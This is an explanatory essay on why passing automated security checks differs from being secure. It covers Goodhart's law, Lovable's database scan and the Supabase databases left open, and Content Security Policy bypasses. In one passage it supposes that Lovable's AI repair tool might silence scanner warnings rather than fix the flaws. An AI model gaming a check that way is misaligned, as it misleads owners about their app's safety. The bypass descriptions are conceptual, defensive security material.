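# When passing a security check is mistaken for being secure

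## How a check can pass software that is unsafe

An automated security check is a program that inspects other software and reports whether it passes. Companies run these checks before they merge a programmer's change into their main code, and app platforms run them before an owner can publish an app. A check acts as a gate when software cannot go forward without passing it. Gates are quick, cost little to run, and apply the same rule to everyone. But they also let unsafe software through, and the people who rely on the pass often cannot tell.

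### What a gate measures

A sign-up form that rejects a new password unless it has at least eight characters, including a digit and a symbol, is a small gate of this kind. The site's owner wants a particular property, that nobody can get into the account by guessing. The form can't observe that property, so it checks the number and type of characters as a proxy, an observable stand-in. "Password1!" satisfies the rule, but any decent guessing program will try it early. If the form accepts it, that is a false pass, an unsafe item that the gate lets through.

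The form judges a password rather than a program, but gates on software have the same parts. Suppose the property is that no user of an app can read another user's records. One way to check this is to look in the app's settings for a rule that restricts access to the database, as a scan at the app-building service Lovable did. This kind of check, called a presence check, shows whether a protective control exists but not whether it works. A behavioural test logs in as one user, requests another user's records and checks what comes back. A behavioural test of the password would run a guessing program against it.

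A proxy can fail in two ways. It may never have tracked the property it stands for. For example, a platform might treat a privacy notice as a sign that an app keeps its data safe, when leaky apps carry such notices as often as sound ones do. That check is useless even if nobody games it, and anyone could discover the fault on the first day by comparing notices with leaks in a sample of apps. Alternatively, the proxy may have tracked the property well enough until people began working to satisfy it. In that case, a first-day comparison would show that the proxy works, but the result would go out of date once the check was in force.

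The password rule probably belongs to the second kind, though the evidence about its early days is thin. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, trace it to Morris and Thompson, who saw in the 1970s that users were choosing English words and recommended mixing in capitals, digits and special characters. They assumed that people forced to include such characters would choose something close to a random string, but later empirical work found that the rules do not have this effect. This took a long time to discover, partly because Morris and Thompson also recommended storing each password only as a salted hash, a scrambled form that nobody can simply read back. Sites that followed this sound advice could not easily see what their users had chosen.

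Optimisation pressure separates the two kinds of failure. It is any process that changes software until it passes the check, and it can come from a developer with a deadline, an attacker, an AI agent or the procedure that trains an AI model. It doesn't require bad intent, since a user who types "Password1!" to meet a site's password rules only wants an account.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

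The general statement about proxies under pressure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money, and each chose the measure that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper on British monetary management in the conference volumes it published in 1976. A first-person account, which a central-banking blog reposted without attribution as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

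Hoskin later wrote, in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known form in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's sentence is more memorable, but Goodhart's is more exact about what collapses, which is the relationship between the measure and the property it is meant to track. The property itself may get worse, stay the same or even improve when this happens.

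According to the blog, authorities that set a target also have a reason to show that it has been met, so they may not intervene when they see someone manipulating the result. A body that runs a security gate can be in the same position, because it may look bad or lose customers if many applicants fail.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) state the adage more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They write G(s) for the true goal in a given state s and M(s) for the proxy. A "regulator" with incomplete knowledge of G accepts every state where M(s) reaches a threshold c. This describes a security gate fairly well, with s as the software, G as its safety, M as the scanner's score and c as the pass mark. By their definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse, so the law does not cover a proxy that never tracked the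 goal. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional variant can occur whenever someone selects items using an imperfect measure. If the score is the true safety plus some random error, the items with the highest scores tend to be safe, but also to have errors that raised their scores. Suppose safety and error are independent, follow bell curves around zero and vary by the same amount. An app that scores ten points above average is then, on average, only five points safer than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. In security, the top apps in a scanner's ranking include some with flaws that the scanner happens to miss. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of inexact measure avoids the effect, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest variant to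 beat, by applying Bayes' rule. They can both be right, because a reader who knows the size of the error can discount the scores but still can't tell which high scores were raised by error.

How much harm the error does depends on how it is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the error follows a bell curve. The effect is strong when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, where huge errors are still rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In that case, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. This suggests judging a gate by its worst mistakes as well as its average accuracy. A scanner that is slightly off on everything may be safer to rely on than one that is nearly always right but occasionally gives a perfect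 score to very unsafe software.

In the extremal variant, selecting for extreme values of a measure leads to cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, which changes how the highest readings relate to damage. In security, ordinary apps with fewer scanner warnings may have fewer flaws, but the apps with no warnings include those written in a programming language the scanner cannot read.

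In the causal variant, the regulator's own action makes the check uninformative. For example, a company notices that its careful teams keep a file explaining how to report a security flaw, and it has a script add that file to every project. Once every project has one, the file no longer distinguishes careful teams from others. The company made no measurement error and may have fully understood the original correlation.

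The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. Someone who writes a malicious package can run it through a public scanner before release and publish only a version that raises no warning. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cobra effects in this variant. The term comes from a supposed episode in colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In these cases, the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the metric. Permission to publish is such a reward, and an app owner who wants it has reason to find the easiest change that turns a fail into a pass.

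### Why no number of passes proves security

These mechanisms would do less damage if people could occasionally observe security directly and correct the proxy. That is expensive, and it is also hard for a logical reason. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure. A system without known flaws may still have flaws that nobody has found. Calling it secure means claiming that certain events will never happen to it, and no period without those events, however long, can prove that claim.

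In Herley's analysis, a condition such as passing a particular scan is sufficient for security if every system that meets it will avoid bad outcomes, and necessary if every system that will avoid bad outcomes meets it. A single breached system that met the condition refutes a claim of sufficiency. Refuting a claim of necessity would take a system that will avoid bad outcomes without meeting the condition, and nobody can ever observe that a system will avoid them. Herley says he used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that longer passwords are necessary, because somebody might guess his tomorrow.

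He mainly objects to the claim that a countermeasure is necessary. No evidence can count against such a claim, so people keep adding countermeasures as new attacks appear and have no evidence that would justify removing any. Some of the resulting lists are impossible to follow. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to the others. But someone who thought this was necessary for 100 accounts, with passwords of moderate strength (40 random bits each), would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 places of π.

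People who rely on a security check tend to treat passing it as both necessary for safety, when they reject software that fails, and sufficient, when they trust software that passes. The second assumption is the dangerous one, but it is also the one that evidence can refute, because every known case of unsafe software passing the check disproves it. Checks that only confirm a safeguard is present are especially prone to such false passes. A particular database may need an access rule to be safe, but the existence of a rule does not establish that it keeps anyone out.

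Herley explains that even if software that passed a check were breached as often as software that did not, this would rarely settle whether meeting the check's requirements makes software safer. A backup defence makes no difference until the main one fails, just as lifeboats make no difference unless the ship sinks. Attackers may leave a weakness alone because they have found an easier way in. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a statistically significant result would probably require several years of data on millions of users. As a partial remedy, he proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim that the measure would make a difference was false.

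Cryptographers have a stronger reply. Krawczyk, whom Herley and van Oorschot quote, grants that no measurement or simulation can show that attacks on a cryptographic scheme are infeasible, and concludes that the only way to show it is to reason within a formal mathematical model. The researcher states what the attacker can and cannot do, then proves that no attacker within those limits succeeds. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, has such a proof, which assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. The result is narrower than an unqualified claim that the scheme is secure, but researchers can prove it.

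Herley and van Oorschot accept that such proofs rule out important classes of attack, but argue that this does not make formal methods superior to observation, because a proof covers a mathematical system rather than the real one that attackers face. Their example is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers had proved a variant of it secure, but Degabriele and colleagues describe how two of their own group helped to break it. The proof was mathematically correct, but its model left out the different ways in which real implementations report errors, and those differences revealed small amounts of the protected information.

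The SSH attack is a reason not to treat the proof as a guarantee about the real world, but it doesn't refute the idea of security relative to a stated attacker. Ordinary gates can use the same idea without proofs. The goal "A logged-in user cannot fetch another user's records through the app's public interface" specifies an attacker and an action that a tester can attempt. Herley notes that people can observe whether a system meets goals of this kind, but not whether it is secure as such. It remains uncertain whether meeting them is enough, and it isn't when an attacker "steps outside" the model. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Popper and Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through such counterexamples, as theories in science and theorems in mathematics do. On that view, a pass means that the software withstood the attacks tested for the stated attacker,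 and each successful attack gives testers something to add to their list.

### A calculation with 1,000 apps

In this fictional example, we know which apps are unsafe, though no real operator would. A platform hosts 1,000 apps, of which 100 are unsafe. Its scanner flags 60 of the unsafe apps and mistakenly flags 45 of the 900 safe ones. So 105 apps fail and 895 pass, including 40 that are unsafe. The scanner is mediocre, but its results are still informative. An app picked at random has a 10% chance of being unsafe, compared with 4.5% for an app that passes and 57% for one that fails.

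The platform then announces that it will remove every flagged app that does not pass. The owners of the 45 safe apps make a harmless change and pass. Of the 60 owners with unsafe apps, 40 fix the flaw. The other 20 change only what the scanner looks at, which removes the warning but leaves the flaw.

| | Before owners respond | After owners respond |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that pass | 895 | 1,000 |
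| Unsafe apps that pass | 40 | 60 |
| Share of passing apps that are unsafe | 4.5% | 6% |
| Share of failing apps that are unsafe | 57% | no app fails |
| Unsafe apps on the platform | 100 | 60 |

The scanner has made the platform safer overall, with 40 fewer unsafe apps, but a pass no longer helps people decide whether to trust a particular app. Apps that passed used to have a 4.5% risk of being unsafe, compared with 10% for all apps on the platform. Now the risk is 6% for both.

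Of the 60 remaining false passes, 40 were there from the start because the scanner missed the flaws, without any owner hiding them. The other 20 arose when owners under pressure to pass silenced the warning instead of fixing the flaw. Manheim and Garrabrant class this kind of low-effort response to a reward as a cobra effect. Even a few such owners can raise the share of passing apps that are unsafe. If only five of the 60 owners whose real flaws were flagged had silenced the warning and the other 55 had made real repairs, 45 of the 1,000 passing apps would be unsafe, a slightly larger share than the original 40 in 895.

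Even if all 60 owners had honestly repaired their apps, the scanner could no longer tell safe apps from unsafe ones, because every app would pass. In that case, 4% of passing apps would be unsafe, a lower share than before. Once every app passes, the owners' honesty affects only how many of those apps are unsafe.

The platform's operator sees only that the pass rate has risen from 89.5% to 100%, and running the scanner again will return 100% again. To learn that 60 unsafe apps remain, the operator needs evidence from outside the scan, such as a breach or a tester's attack on the running apps. Planting known flaws and counting how many the scanner caught would have exposed its original blind spot before any owner had reason to respond to it.

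## Lovable's security scan and the databases it left open

Lovable is a Swedish service that builds websites and apps from plain-language descriptions. From March 2025 onwards, several outsiders requested data from running Lovable apps as strangers and recorded what the apps returned. Lovable introduced a security scan about a month after the first of these tests and has extended it since.

### Rules as the only barrier

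The usual advice for web apps is not to let users connect directly to the database. Instead, a server receives the user's request, decides what that user may see, and fetches only that. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, compares this to delivering people's mail to their homes instead of letting them into the post office. The security executive Alex Stamos told him that a developer can allow direct connections safely, but that the odds of getting it right are "extremely low".

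In the Lovable apps in this case, code in the visitor's browser directly queries a database at Supabase, a hosting company whose service is built on the open-source database PostgreSQL. The browser sends a key that anyone can find in the page's code, and Supabase intends this key to be public. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer says he at first mistook the visible key for the fault.

Because the key is public, the only thing that stops a stranger from reading a whole table is row-level security (RLS), a PostgreSQL feature that checks each row against rules called policies before returning it. A typical policy releases a row only if its owner is the logged-in user. RLS can be turned on or off for each table, and PostgreSQL ignores a table's policies while it is off. Supabase's *Advisors*, the documentation for the company's automatic checks, covers most of the combinations in the table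 below, which assumes that visitors have the ordinary permission to query the data through Supabase's public interface.

| Configuration | Does a rule exist? | Who can read the rows |
|---|---|---|
| RLS off, no rule | No | Anyone |
| Rule written, but RLS off | Yes | Anyone |
| RLS on, no rule | No | Nobody |
| RLS on, rule that is always true | Yes | Everyone the rule covers, which may be all visitors or all logged-in users |
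| RLS on, owner-only rule | Yes | Each logged-in user, who sees only their own rows |
| RLS on, two permissive rules joined by OR | Yes | Anyone whom either rule lets see the row |

A table with a rule but with row-level security (RLS) off is open to strangers, and so is a table whose rule allows every visitor. A table with RLS on and no rule is closed to them. A scan that checked only whether a rule exists would therefore pass both open tables and fail the closed one.

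Turning on RLS for a table without adding a rule also locks out the app, which cannot show users any of the table's data until someone adds one. The quickest rule that restores access is one that is always true. Supabase lists forgotten placeholders and examples copied from documentation among the common sources of such rules. The pressure to add one can therefore come from wanting a working app, before anyone thinks about passing a scan.

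When a table has several permissive rules, PostgreSQL releases a row if any one of them allows it. Adding another can therefore only widen access, although people who think of rules as successive checks expect the opposite. In *How `OR` in a Postgres RLS policy leaked every flagged row*, a developer writing as divenrastdus describes opening a new account and finding two notes that belonged to another user. The notes were public samples, but they should not have appeared in the new user's personal library. PostgreSQL also has restrictive rules, which must all hold before it releases a row, and the developer recommends these for limits that should always apply.

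Even when a table's rules are correct, a view (a stored query that people can read like a table) can expose every row the rules were meant to withhold. Supabase's *Row Level Security* guide warns that views ignore the underlying table's rules by default.

### Palmer and Low's scan of March 2025

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Lovable's competitor Replit, found that a slightly altered query to Linkable returned the site's whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. Linkable was built with Lovable and turns a LinkedIn profile into a personal website. When Palmer reported this publicly, Lovable denied there was a problem and then, by his account, deleted its posts and took the site down for a time.

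The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, ran a script over the 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. The script opened each project's homepage, recorded the requests the page sent to outside services, and tried to obtain all the data behind each request. It found 303 endpoints (addresses where software answers requests) that gave out too much data, across 170 projects, or 10.3% of the total. The list of projects itself came from a showcase endpoint that lacked RLS.

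This was a behavioural test, but the 10.3% could still be too high or too low. The script visited only homepages and never logged in, so it missed anything exposed deeper in an app. It also could not distinguish data left open by mistake from data the owner meant to be public. Of the six example addresses Palmer gives, three belong to functions that return a token or key, and the other three to tables. Lovable treats unprotected server functions as a separate problem from RLS, so perfect rules on every table would not have closed all 303 endpoints.

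Palmer's employer competes with Lovable, so it had an interest in the result. But on 14 April an engineer at Palantir, who Palmer says was working independently, posted that he had got into several sites on Lovable's recommendation page. Albergotti reports that the engineer found home addresses, personal debts and secret keys in 47 minutes. Later studies by companies that do not compete with Lovable have also found many open databases.

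Lovable released its security scan on 24 April 2025, in a new version of its service. When Palmer tested Linkable again on 24 May, a visitor who had not logged in could still read everything and write to the database. Palmer added a record for himself and marked it as paid without paying. RLS now appeared to work for logged-in users, so a tester who tried only logged-in accounts would have concluded that the site was fixed.

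Palmer presents the retest of Linkable, a site he says a Lovable employee maintained, as a sign that serious flaws persisted despite the scan. He does not say that anyone had scanned the site or that it had passed, so the retest shows that the site was still unsafe after Lovable introduced the scan, but not that the scan had wrongly passed it.

On 29 May the flaw became public as CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), insufficient RLS in Lovable up to 15 April let attackers read or write arbitrary tables of the sites it generated without logging in. The entry is marked "disputed" because Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. A copy of the record at Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), still included the dispute after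 an update in April 2026 and listed a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Lovable's stated objection in that note is about responsibility, and it does not deny there that strangers could read the data. Its position is defensible for a maker of tools, but it fits badly with what the company had been telling customers, many of whom had no technical training. In April, according to Albergotti, Lovable told them that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it also suggested a human security review for sensitive data.

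### What the scan could detect

Palmer wrote that the new scan "merely checks for the existence of any RLS policy", and so gave a false sense of security. Albergotti, who had read Palmer's report, wrote that the scan checks whether access controls are enabled. A table that has a policy but has RLS turned off would pass the first test and fail the second. By either description, the scan did not check whether the policies were correct.

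In *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025), posted on 9 June, Lovable wrote that the scan runs automatically before an owner publishes an app and uses Supabase's Security Advisor, a set of programmed checks on the database. Lovable acknowledged that "sometimes incorrect database security setups slip through" and announced a second tool, an AI reviewer that examines the whole app. It did not promise that either tool would make an app completely secure. The post gives no date for the switch to the advisor, so the scan of 24 April may have worked differently.

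If Lovable did use the advisor from the beginning, Palmer's description was a little too harsh. A June 2024 copy of the advisor's code, *splinter.sql*, already did more than search for rules. It reported errors for tables that had rules but had RLS turned off, and for views that bypass the rules. It also gave a low-level notice when a table had RLS on but no rules. It gave a warning for two or more permissive rules covering the same users and action, but classed this as a performance issue because evaluating several rules slows the database down.

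By September 2026 Supabase listed a check for rules that are always true. The check is number 24 in a series, and the 2024 code begins with the lowest numbers in order, so Supabase probably added it later, but may not have done so before April 2025. If it had not, an app with RLS on and an always-true rule on every table would have passed the advisor's checks on the content of its rules while showing all its data to strangers. Palmer's criticism would then have been right about the configuration that matters most, even if "existence" was too simple a description of what the advisor checked.

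Some tools exempt always-true rules that only allow reading, because public pages need them. Supabase's documentation describes no such exemption for its check. It lists rules that make every row readable among the patterns the check detects, and its worked example is a rule that lets any logged-in user read everyone's sensitive information. It lists public blogs and product catalogues as false positives, for which the owner can suppress the warning. The code may not match the documentation, so an operator who relies on the check could add an always-true read rule to a test database and see whether a warning appears.

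Supabase can also rate a problem as less severe after a change that makes the data no safer. Suppose a table of users contains password hashes and social security numbers, and RLS is off. According to the documentation, this produces two errors, one for the missing RLS and one for column names that suggest sensitive data. If the owner then turns RLS on and adds a rule that is true for every visitor, both errors disappear, because those checks apply only to tables with RLS off. A single warning about the rule replaces them, although strangers can still read all the same social security numbers.

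In one of Supabase's own examples, a company wants its employees to see the records of colleagues who are in their own department and below them in grade. A developer writes one permissive rule for the department and another for the grade. Because PostgreSQL joins the rules with OR, employees can see everyone in their department and everyone in the company at or below their own grade. The advisor warns about the two rules, and Supabase suggests merging them into one. If the merged rule still uses OR, the warning goes away but employees can see the same records as before.

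But the suggested rule still joins the two conditions with "or". It also reverses the comparison of grades, so employees can now see everyone at or above their own grade, and someone on the lowest grade could read every record in the company. The warning would stop anyway, because the check counts permissive rules and only one is left. The mistake is in a documentation page, and there is no evidence that anyone lost data through it.

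A settings check cannot detect other mistakes because the settings look normal. Kurtoğlu, a developer who sells a kit for auditing Supabase databases, gives the example of an app that serves several organisations. Its rule lets any member of an organisation access that organisation's data, but does not separate the organisations for someone who belongs to two of them. Tests using accounts that belong to only one organisation all pass. He says that Supabase's checks catch the easy cases and are worth running first, but cannot evaluate whether an existing rule is correct. He has a commercial reason to say so, but Supabase agrees. In April 2026, Supabase's *Feature Preview* acknowledged that verifying the correctness of RLS rules "has always been a gap" and introduced a trial tool that runs a query as a chosen user, logged in or not. At the time, the tool could test reading but not writing.

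### Open databases found in 2026

In February 2026 the tech entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an AI education app that Lovable hosted and featured on its Discover page. He found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the worst was reversed access logic that blocked logged-in users and gave full access to visitors who had not logged in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts.

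Unlike an app with a missing or always-true rule, this one had a control that did turn people away. A scan that looked for access logic would have found the control, and even a tester who confirmed that it could refuse a request would have been reassured. To expose the flaw, a test had to include a stranger asking for data. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that Lovable again held users responsible for fixing security issues before publishing.

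Coverage of the case also repeated the 2025 figures in a misleading way. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reported flaws in 170 of "Lovable's 1,645 apps", although 1,645 was only the number of projects Palmer and Low took from the showcase. The title also refers to malware, but the vulnerabilities Khan described were not malware.

In September the security company UpGuard published a much broader study. Its researchers collected about 300,000 web domains with links to Supabase and tried to read a table called "users" on each, according to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. They could read tables in 16,326 databases without logging in, and more than half of those databases contained signs of personal data. A Canadian immigration service had stored 884 passwords as plain text in one, and an African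 consulate had exposed the details of about 25,000 people in another.

UpGuard found that some of the developers had turned on row-level security (RLS) but written poor rules. A check that only tested whether RLS was on, or whether rules existed, would have passed those tables. Clubic doesn't report how many such cases there were, so their share of the 16,326 is unknown.

The study covers Supabase customers in general, and Lovable's apps are only some of them. Clubic quotes the researchers as saying that AI coding agents created all the sites. Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports a more careful statement from the same researchers, that the affected systems were not necessarily all made with AI. The default settings may matter more than who wrote the code. According to Clubic, Supabase had turned RLS on by default for tables created in its visual editor but not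 for those created by a program, which is how coding agents create them. Origo adds that Supabase changed the system in 2026 to make accidental exposure of new databases less likely. A safer default also protects owners who never read a scan report.

In November, Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reported that the German security firm Crissy Field had taken 159,041 Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Of these, 34,545 ran on Supabase, and 24,664 of those returned database records without any login. The researchers sent only read requests, using the key that each page gives to every visitor. They found more than 1,000 passport records in one database and over 200,000 chat messages in another.

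The 24,664 projects make up 71% of those on Supabase, but 71% is not a confirmed leak rate, because some database records, such as a restaurant's menu, are meant to be public. Readable email addresses are a better sign of a mistake. The researchers found them on 7,403 sites, or 21% of the projects on Supabase, though some may be business contacts that belong on a public page. The sample is also not representative. It contains projects that a web archive happened to collect, while Lovable reports more than 50 million projects in all. Such an archive probably contains few apps that were never public or that nobody linked to.

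These differences explain why the studies' percentages vary so much. Palmer and Low found problems in 10.3% of showcased projects by following the requests on their homepages. UpGuard's 16,326 databases equal about 5% of the domains it examined, but it searched for one particular table name, on sites made with many different tools. Crissy Field counted every project that returned any records. The percentages are therefore not evidence that exposure rose from 10% to 71% between 2025 and 2026.

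Lovable responded to Crissy Field's findings by calling them a known, industry-wide problem with how Supabase is configured. UpGuard's results support the claim that the problem extends well beyond Lovable, but they do not show whether Lovable's apps are exposed more or less often than others.

These studies establish that many databases stayed open after the scan became available, but not how many of the exposed apps had passed a scan. An app may be open because its owner published it before the scan existed, because the owner saw a warning and published anyway, or because someone changed the rules after a clean scan. Only an app that was already open when it passed the scan is a false pass, and an outsider who queries the database cannot distinguish it from the others. Lovable could do so by matching the addresses of exposed apps against its scan records. Until someone with access to those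 records does this, the number of false passes could be small or large.

### Lovable's checks in December 2026

By December 2026 Lovable had two groups of checks. One runs automatically before an app is published and covers the database's rules and settings, packages with known vulnerabilities, and tools that the app offers to AI assistants without a login. The database check looks for tables without per-row rules and for "a rule that lets everyone in". In theory, this closes the gap that Palmer described in 2025.

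The advanced checks read all the app's code and look for problems such as private data that the wrong people can see. They also check whether the server code follows the same ownership rules as the database, and whether an action meant for administrators verifies the user's role as well as the login. They might have detected the backwards logic in the app that Khan examined, which fits neither of the two database patterns. But they do not normally run when an app is published. Someone has to start or schedule them, except in one case involving tools for AI assistants. Documentation from November, when Lovable called them the Deep scan, gives their usual running time as 3 to 13 minutes.

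An owner can also publish an app that has failed the scan. If critical findings are open and the app uses Lovable's built-in backend, a dialog offers to send them to Lovable for repair, but the owner can publish anyway. Administrators can block publication while critical findings remain, but this setting is on by default only in new workspaces on Lovable's Enterprise plan. It is therefore harder to blame the scan for a particular exposed app, because the scan may have flagged it.

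Lovable now says in its documentation that its checks "can't guarantee that your app is secure" or replace a full review, and it recommends a professional for apps with sensitive data. It also explains that "No issues found" means only that the latest scan did not find any. This is much more accurate than the assurance it gave in April 2025, but the people most likely to misread a clean result are those who do not look for the documentation.

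The repair button adds pressure to optimise for passing the scan. An owner can send all open findings to Lovable's AI at once, and an optional setting lets the AI fix some database findings while it builds. The number of findings then falls, but an owner without technical training is unlikely to be able to tell from the new rules whether the AI repaired the flaws or only silenced the warnings. No published study measures how often the AI does each. Lovable advises owners to review and test every fix.

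Lovable offers a behavioural test through an integration with the security firm Aikido. AI agents attack the running app with real requests and try to get past its login and permissions. Lovable clearly distinguishes this test from its own checks, which read code and settings, and recommends it before a major release. Aikido bills separately for the test, so owners who don't pay extra get only Lovable's own checks.

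### Can a scanner know what is meant to be public?

Defenders of a settings scan can reply that it can't detect which data the owner wants to publish. The same always-true read rule is a mistake on a table of medical notes but correct on a table of blog posts. A scan that failed every such rule would block many harmless apps, and owners would soon start dismissing its warnings.

The tools' own documentation is good evidence for this. The PostgreSQL manual uses an always-true read rule in an ordinary example, where everyone may view a table of users but each user may change only their own row. React Doctor's *supabase rls policy risk*, which describes a check in a different code scanner, says the check deliberately does not flag explicit public-read rules. Supabase takes both positions on one page. To fix an exposed table of login details, it suggests moving some columns into a public profiles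 table with an always-true read rule. Going by the page's description, Supabase's own check for such rules would flag this one.

The defence is much weaker for write access than for read access. Few owners want strangers to be able to change any row, and React Doctor does flag always-true rules that allow it. At Linkable, a visitor who had not logged in could create a record and mark it as paid, which no one could reasonably assume the owner wanted.

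The defence also doesn't cover a table that has an owner-only rule but has row-level security (RLS) turned off. A rule that limits each user to their own rows shows that the table is not meant to be public. The same is true of an app that blocks logged-in users but admits visitors who haven't logged in. In both cases, the software contains evidence of what its owner intended but does something else.

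Even for read access, a scanner can find some evidence of whether data should be private. Supabase already has a list of column names that suggest private data, such as "password", "passport_number" and "diagnosis", but according to its documentation, it applies the list only where RLS is off. Applying it to tables with always-true rules too would distinguish many patient records from many blog posts. Column names are only another proxy, and a column called "notes" may contain anything, but checking them would catch some of the worst cases with little extra work.

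Lovable has more information about what an app is for than a general database tool has, because its customers describe what they want the app to do. In June 2025 it claimed that its AI reviewer "understands how your specific app should work". To the extent that this is true, the company can't say it doesn't know what the owner wants. If a customer asked for a private diary, the reviewer has good reason to flag a rule that lets everyone read every entry.

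If doubt remains, the platform can ask the owner. Lovable's current design partly does this by letting an owner dismiss a finding with the reason "This is intended". That answer is less reliable when the owner doesn't understand the finding. UpGuard attributes many of the open databases to creators who did not know about their security settings, and such a person may well choose that reason just to clear the warning. A better prompt would show the owner what a stranger can currently fetch, such as the first few customer names and email addresses, and ask whether that is all right, which even someone who has never heard of row-level security can answer.

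Once the owner has answered, the platform can record which users may do what to each table and test every combination on the running app. The defence is right that a scanner can't work out the owner's wishes from the rules alone, but that is a reason to ask the owner before declaring that an app has no issues.

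## Content Security Policy: a web protection that is often present and rarely effective

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a backup defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run inside another site's pages. A website sends its CSP to every visitor's browser, which makes it easier to study than the rules that left the databases behind Lovable's apps open. Outsiders could query those databases but could not read the rules. Researchers have collected CSPs in bulk and worked out what each one would stop. Most of the policies that try to defend against cross-site scripting fail to do so.

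### How a policy limits scripts

Suppose a shop prints customers' reviews on its product pages. One review contains code, and the shop's server copies it into the page without marking it as plain text. Every browser that opens the page may then run the code as if the shop had written it, so the code can read what the visitor sees on the page and place orders in the visitor's name. This is cross-site scripting, or XSS. The main remedy is for the server to check what users submit and encode it so that browsers display it as text. CSP is a backup for when the server fails to do this. An early draft of the CSP standard from W3C (2014), the body that publishes the web's technical standards, recommends it as "defense-in-depth" and not as a first line of defence.

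A site usually sends its policy in a header, a line of settings that comes with the page. The most important setting for XSS is `script-src`, which lists the scripts the browser may run. If a policy includes it, the browser blocks inline scripts (code written in the page itself rather than in a separate file) unless the policy makes an exception. The code in the shop's review is inline, so this default would stop it.

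| Policy | Code injected into the page itself | Script from the attacker's server | Script from an unsafe address on a trusted domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| `script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline'` | Runs | Blocked | Runs if the address is on the site itself |
| `script-src 'self' https://cdn.example` | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |
| `script-src 'nonce-k7Qz41xW'` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A policy with `'unsafe-inline'` stops an attacker from loading a script from elsewhere, but the attacker can put all the code directly in the page instead. Like a database rule that is always true, the policy lets everyone through. Developers add the exception because their own pages contain inline scripts, which would otherwise stop working.

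A policy that lists trusted domains assumes that an attacker can't control what those domains serve. An example in web.dev's *Content security policy* trusts the site itself and apis.google.com. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) explains why this assumption often fails. The browser checks where a script comes from, but not who chose its contents. Some addresses, such as those that use a common format called JSONP, include part of the request in the script they return, so whoever makes the request also chooses part of the code. Other domains host AngularJS, a programming library that runs instructions it finds in the page, including any that an attacker put there.

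In either case, the trusted domain is not at fault, and its owner may know nothing about the sites that list it and has no reason to change anything. Listing a single folder instead of the whole domain does not reliably help, because browsers stop checking the folder after a redirect. Domains can also change hands. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains and found that expired or misspelt domains could make lists that looked secure insecure.

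Under a nonce policy, the browser runs only scripts that carry the right random value, wherever they come from. The server generates this value, the nonce, for each page it sends and puts it both in the policy and on every script that the developer wrote or chose. De Ryck stresses in *Demystifying CSP for modern applications* that the nonce must be different on every page load. Otherwise, an attacker who submitted a review yesterday could already know the nonce for a page loaded today.

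A nonce does not help if the attacker's text lands inside a script that already has one. Scripts also often load other scripts that lack the nonce, which the browser then blocks. Weichselbaum and his co-authors proposed the keyword `'strict-dynamic'`, which extends trust from a script to the scripts it loads. But if an attacker can influence the address from which a trusted script loads another, the browser will run whatever is there, although a list of allowed domains might have blocked it. A site can get both kinds of protection by sending two policies, because the browser enforces both.

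### What the 2016 study found

The researchers worked at Google and took their data from one of its search indexes, which covered about 106 billion addresses on a billion hostnames. About 1.7 million hostnames sent a CSP. Around a million of those belonged to five e-commerce applications, which had only a few distinct policies between them. To keep these from dominating the results, the researchers replaced random values with placeholders, sorted the settings and counted identical policies once. This left 26,011 policies, of which 22,425 were in force and tried to limit scripts.

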